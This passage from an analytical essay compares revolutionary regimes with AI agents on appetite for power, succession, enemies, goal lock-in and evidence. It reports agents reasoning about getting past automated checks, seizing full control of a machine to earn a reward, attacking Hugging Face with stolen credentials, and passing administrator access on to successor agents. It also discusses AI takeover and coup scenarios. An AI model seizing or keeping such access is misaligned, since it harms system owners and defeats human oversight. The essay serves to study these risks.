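METR also found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by people. A group that planned to keep its access for long would have had good reason to worry about the people who could take it away. However, the AI agents that searched the records could have missed subtler attempts to hide.

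The model's behavior during training is more concerning. OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that it had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment. In one example, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Hendrycks and colleagues expected intrinsification under these conditions, but the increase in probing is equally consistent with a model learning that extra access often works. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer plainly useless access to versions of the model saved during training.

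### Access that outlived the agents

Individual agents did not hold power for long, but what they had gained often passed to others. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents, some of which also assigned work to others.

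Access also survived without a deliberate handover. On 19 July, after the period that METR studied, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the internal service that anyone could read. According to OpenAI, they used it to regain administrator access and then took control of more of the company's research systems. These agents ran a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff intervened and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

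Power can become entrenched this way even if no agent wants it to last. The agents that first gained the access were trying to raise their own test scores, and their successors found it useful for another test. Replacing the model did not solve the problem, because the access remained in the system.

There is some evidence of how agents behaved when access stopped being useful or available. One coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's network might lead to the programs used in the test. After the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if it used power only as a means. But its run ended shortly afterwards, which could also explain the apparent loss of interest. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one told the others that a stolen credential no longer worked, and another considered creating a replacement but decided to wait. Most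 of the leading agents had already stopped by then, so these reactions are weak evidence of what the whole group would have done.

A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. They probably had no chance to submit their answers, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped attacking once they had what they needed. Even an undisturbed test would not have shown this, because an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot finish its task and then choose whether to keep its access.

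Researchers could adapt *SysAdmin*, in which an agent already does ten tasks on the same machine, to test whether the agent gives up access it no longer needs. They could let it acquire extra access for the third task, make that access useless for the remaining seven, and offer an easy way to give it up. If the agent kept the access, they could then add a penalty for keeping it, to distinguish inertia from a change of goal.

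## Where the comparison between regimes and AI agents holds and fails

The history of revolutionary governments helps predict what AI agents will do only if similar causes operate in both. A ruler may cling to office because he enjoys it, because ambitious newcomers have replaced his old colleagues, or because he fears an invasion. Each of these causes could be weaker, stronger, or absent in an AI agent.

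### Appetite for power

Many people believe that power corrupts. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, relied on an evolutionary explanation of this belief and argued that it would not apply to a well-designed AI.

His explanation starts with a man in an ancestral tribe who wants to be chief. If he told the others that he wanted more wives and a larger share of the meat, few would support him. He would be more convincing if he sincerely believed that the present chief was corrupt and that he himself would rule for everyone's good. If he then came to enjoy power and used it to favour his family, he would leave more descendants. Over many generations, evolution would favour people who start as honest idealists and become self-serving after they win, without planning or foreseeing the change.

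Yudkowsky concluded that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so someone's feeling that the whole tribe would benefit if he seized power is poor evidence that it would. He therefore recommended a strict rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. He thought a well-designed AI would not need the rule, because the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation that the AI would lack.

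He was writing about a "Friendly AI", one whose designers succeeded in giving it good goals, so his argument offers little reassurance about an AI with bad ones. The argument also covers only displacement, not entrenchment. An agent that doesn't want power for its own sake might still keep it because it is useful, as Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would.

The evolutionary story remains untested. Yudkowsky accepted that readers might call it a just-so story. He also saw a problem with it, which is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the rest, so would-be chiefs would have had less to gain. Stalin is an awkward case for the story because he indulged himself little for a man with almost unlimited power. He used his power mostly to get more of it and to kill people he considered enemies. Yudkowsky could answer that evolution gives people appetites, not plans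 for having children, so a modern ruler might crave power and have no interest in luxury. But if the story fits both greedy and austere tyrants, it is little help in predicting which rulers will change, or how.

A person may become corrupt without a change of character. People admire a builder who finds jobs for his friends, but if he becomes a minister and keeps doing it, he is corrupt. A ruler with ordinary loyalties and grudges can do far more harm in office than before, without any new goal. Similarly, an AI agent that habitually works around obstacles in small tasks could do far more harm if it kept the habit in a job where it controlled something important.

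AI agents could also acquire an appetite for power without evolving it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who seize power and justify it afterwards. Developers then train the models with rewards, which could lead them to value power for its own sake after first using it as a means (intrinsification). Neither route makes the appetite inevitable. Human writing also contains many condemnations of tyrants, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly sought access for a narrow purpose connected with their test.

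### Experiments on power and character

The dominant psychological theory of how power affects people, which Keltner and colleagues proposed in 2003, is that power makes people notice rewards and act with less restraint, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), an analysis led by Tyler Sabey, pooled 813 samples with almost 270,000 participants and found good support for the theory. It also found that power affected behaviour largely through emotion. This was a surprise, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), because psychologists had long assumed that power mainly alters how people think.

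Emotion is important to how power makes people bolder, so an agent without comparable feelings would not become bolder in this way. This partly supports Yudkowsky. But becoming bolder is different from becoming corrupt, since a bolder ruler might pursue his original programme harder.

Holding power can also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2025) pooled 245 samples and found that holding power directly increased inhibited behaviour, perhaps because a position of power brings responsibilities. But people who held power also tended to feel powerful, which made them less inhibited.

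The evidence that power makes people selfish is weaker. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The effect varied with whether others could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal participants received.

*When those who know do share* describes experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information from their group. In the first, participants who were focused on the task shared an average of 1.71 important pieces of private information if they had little power, and 0.80 if they had a lot. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (1.62 and 1.15) and the third (1.71 and 1.37). Participants in the third experiment who had a group goal instead shared an average of 2.06 pieces, whether they were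 powerful or not.

In many experiments of this kind, researchers ask participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, instead of giving them power, and then measure what they do next. Lammers and colleagues (2017) found that the effect of this exercise on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily the memory came to mind, and suggested this could explain some failed replications. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies that, overall, found no evidence that feeling powerful changes how much people care about their reputation.

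A related claim, that people of high social class behave worse, has also done poorly when tested. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* repeated two well-known field studies with preregistered plans and found no such link.

Across published studies, people with power behave unethically more often on average, but power may not be the reason. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did. Dominant people tend to get power, so dishonesty would be common among the powerful even if power did not change anyone. According to the study, the link between power and dishonesty should be weaker where people take turns in office, as delegates did in some of the early English unions that Michels described.

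The laboratory studies gave participants far less power than a ruler has, and only for minutes, so they can't show what thirty years in office did to Stalin or Ortega. But they make it more plausible that such men wanted power from the beginning. Selection could also operate on AI agents. If developers keep the models that finish the most tasks, and grabbing extra access helps to finish tasks, they may end up with models that grab access, even if no model's goal changed after deployment.

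### One agent or many

A regime's goals often change when new members join or leaders die. Stalin's new recruits helped him outvote other founders, and China's market reforms followed Mao's death. By contrast, an AI model does not age, and its developer can run thousands of identical copies.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, treats death as a natural limit on how long any set of values lasts. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

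Whether copies of Stalin would have been loyal to him depends on what he wanted. If he wanted a classless society, his copies would have shared that goal, whichever of them was in charge. But if he wanted to be in charge himself, they would have been rivals, since only one of them could rule, and they might have purged one another fairly quickly. Copying therefore works best for an agent that still treats power as a means. An agent that values power for its own sake gets loyal copies only if it doesn't mind which of them holds the power.

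Copies of the same model also behave differently once they start work, because each continues from its own record. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents running the same model took on different roles.

Developers also replace their models, and a new model may have different goals from the old one. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and could then pass on their values exactly. The Bolsheviks had no such control over the factory workers who joined the party in 1924. Developers today have more control, but it is far from exact. Langosco and colleagues' agents, for example, learned to hoard keys even though the reward was correct. Until developers' control improves, replacing a model resembles a change in a party's membership. The new model may also take over whatever the old one gained, as later agents at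 OpenAI did.

Even if no AI ever wants power, a human ruler who does could use AI followers whose obedience never changes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Unlike later generations of revolutionary officers, AI soldiers trained to obey one person would not grow reluctant to shoot at crowds, and AI workers would make strikes useless. The ruler could even discard the allies who had helped him take over. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of them to stage a coup.

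### Enemies

Revolutionary governments often destroyed their opponents at home but could seldom destroy those abroad. The Soviet Union never got rid of the capitalist powers, and Iran has not got rid of Israel or the United States. Revolutionary leaders therefore always had some real danger to point to, so historians can rarely observe how a revolutionary government behaves without enemies.

An AI system with an overwhelming technical lead might eliminate every rival. It might not need to if technology made territory far easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks very advanced technology could make that advantage permanent, particularly between distant stars.

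He adds that a ruler does not need permanent security at the start. A government that is safe for ten years can use them to make itself safe for the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and some arithmetic shows why it matters. A ruler who runs a 10% risk of losing power in every period has less than an even chance of surviving seven periods, and will certainly fall in the end. But if he uses each period to halve the risk in the next, his chance of never falling is:

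0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Revolutionary regimes have not managed this, partly because their unity weakened as the founders died. An AI system that could keep its members and its purpose might avoid that loss of unity.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that permanent control looks remotely possible only if a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. He says that competing immortals are easy to imagine, and that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

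As long as people have computers, somebody could build a rival AI, so even a dominant system with no enemies would have reason to supervise computing indefinitely. Similarly, Lenin never felt able to relax after the civil war.

An agent without an overwhelming lead over its opponents faces the same problem as many revolutionaries did. If it gathers access to protect itself, the people who notice will try to shut it down, which gives it a reason to gather more. An imagined danger can have the same effect, as with the check that OpenAI's agents expected. For now, though, an agent's opponents are in a much stronger position than most counterrevolutionaries were. They own the computers it runs on and can cancel its passwords within minutes, while guerrillas can hide in the mountains for years.

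### Keeping a goal fixed

No revolutionary government has been able to preserve its founders' goals exactly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could do this for extremely long periods. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Lock-in is their term for a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, so that only a few of the many outcomes once possible still have a real chance.

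MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Whenever later systems have learned and changed, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

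A single world power is not necessary. One country could do the same within its own borders, and two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's military and police systems.

Being able to consult a reliable copy of a dead leader would change a lot. In Iran, for example, officials could ask a copy of Khomeini whether the veil law should still be on hold, which they cannot ask him now.

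The argument's first step requires people to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. If they failed, the procedure would preserve the wrong goal just as reliably.

Hanson objects that lasting a long time is different from staying the same. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values still change. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". The comparison with nations is not decisive, because a nation cannot restore its founders from a backup. The comparison with software is stronger, because a stored program stays the same while the systems around it change, until it no longer works properly. An AGI that never learned anything new would have the same problem.

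The agent would therefore have to learn, and whether its goals last depends largely on whether it can learn without changing them. If its goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change, ordinary error correction could preserve them. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AGIs' values will be so neatly separated from everything else. In current language models, knowledge and inclinations are spread through the same weights, so training that adds knowledge can also change inclinations.

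Reloading the original is meant to catch such changes. But the original would have no information about events since its makers stored it, so it would need a briefing before it could evaluate anything. If the briefing came from the systems it was supposed to check, and they had drifted, it could approve the drift. Keeping independent records would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

An agent that preserves its goal perfectly still has to judge how to apply it. A faithful AGI enforcing the Bolsheviks' press decree in 1922 could not have forgotten the promise to restore press freedom, as the party did, but it would have had to decide whether the new order was secure. If it had shared Lenin's view of the danger, it might have kept censoring the press in good faith.

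The lock-in argument is part of Karnofsky's case that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists it among the weakest parts of that case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Today's agents are at the other extreme, and some lose track of their goal within a single long task. Menon and colleagues point out that this weakness currently offers some protection, because an agent that drifts from its goal is less able to carry out a long deception. Making agents resistant to drift will make them more reliable, but it will also make any agent with a bad goal more dangerous.

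Fixing a goal preserves whatever goal the agent has at that moment. MacAskill imagines a future in which people can edit their own preferences, and an extremist proves his loyalty by giving himself an irrevocable preference for his party over every other. The party may have started as a means to a better society, but after the edit he would value it for its own sake, and no later evidence about what it was doing could change that.

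### Whether there was one goal to lose

Revolutionary movements usually have several goals, so whether a movement's original goal was displaced depends partly on whose goal one picks. Lenin and the Kronstadt sailors, for instance, valued soviet democracy differently, and China's communists kept one founding goal while postponing others.

AI agents seem easier to judge than regimes, because somebody has written their goal down. Arike and colleagues wrote their agents' instructions themselves, so they could score drift to two decimal places. Historians of Russia can't measure a regime's drift in any similar way.

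But the agent's actual goal may differ from the written one. Saebo and colleagues think the drift in their coding agents suggests implicit value hierarchies, meaning that a model ranks some values above others although nobody told it to. The evidence is limited, since they compared only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and did little to test causes. If they are right, a model that seems to abandon its goal may be applying a ranking it had all along, much as Deng had favoured household farming long before he had the power to allow it.

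Regimes and AI agents also differ in who sets the goal. Revolutionaries choose their own, so displacement means that they stopped pursuing what they had wanted. An AI agent gets its goal from its developers and users. If it learns a different goal in training, as the agent in the coin game did, this is displacement from the developers' point of view. But such a case doesn't support the idea that power changes those who hold it, and the remedy would be better training, not a limit on how long the agent holds power.

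### The evidence on each side

No AI system has taken over a country and held it, which is the case that matters most. The closest evidence comes from simulations that last a few dozen steps and from agents that controlled parts of a company's computers for days but stopped running before anyone could see whether they would give up their access.

Historians can study real cases of people holding power for decades, but only twenty regimes meet Levitsky and Way's definition of a revolutionary regime, and several of those copied one another's institutions. Historians also can't test whether the Bolsheviks would have closed the censorship office if there had been no civil war. The rulers' private motives are mostly lost, and much of what they wrote was propaganda.

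Unlike historians, AI researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times, remove the threat in half the runs, delete its record, or compare versions saved at different stages of training. They can often read the agent's reasoning too, although a model's written reasoning does not always reveal why it acted. The results may not carry over to later models, which will be more capable and may keep their access for much longer. An agent that returns 500 cloud credits it no longer needs might behave differently with an army, just as the Bolsheviks of 1917 might have returned a borrowed printing press but not state power.

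History is therefore most useful for suggesting causes to look for, such as a threat that the holder of power helps to create or a tool that a successor inherits. Experiments can then show whether a given cause operates in a given model. The table compares regimes and AI agents on the six points.

| Point | Revolutionary regimes | AI agents | How far the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite for power | Rulers may enjoy power, but experiments give weak evidence that it corrupts them | No evolved appetite, though training might produce one | Weakly; both may keep power simply because it is useful |
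| One agent or many | Founders die, and newcomers bring other goals | Copies do not age, but developers replace models and run them in teams | Well for successive models and teams, poorly for one model that stays in place |
| Enemies | Foreign rivals nearly always remain | A system with an overwhelming lead might remove its rivals | Well, unless one system gets far ahead |
| Keeping a goal fixed | No government can restore its founders | Exact copies are possible, but learning may still change goals | Fairly well for today's agents, perhaps not for later ones |
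| One clear goal | Movements have several goals, and members rank them differently | Written instructions may differ from what the model learned | Well, except that other people set an AI agent's goal |
| Evidence | Decades of real power, but few cases and no experiments | Many repeatable experiments, but no case of power held after a takeover | Each side has the kind of evidence that the other lacks |
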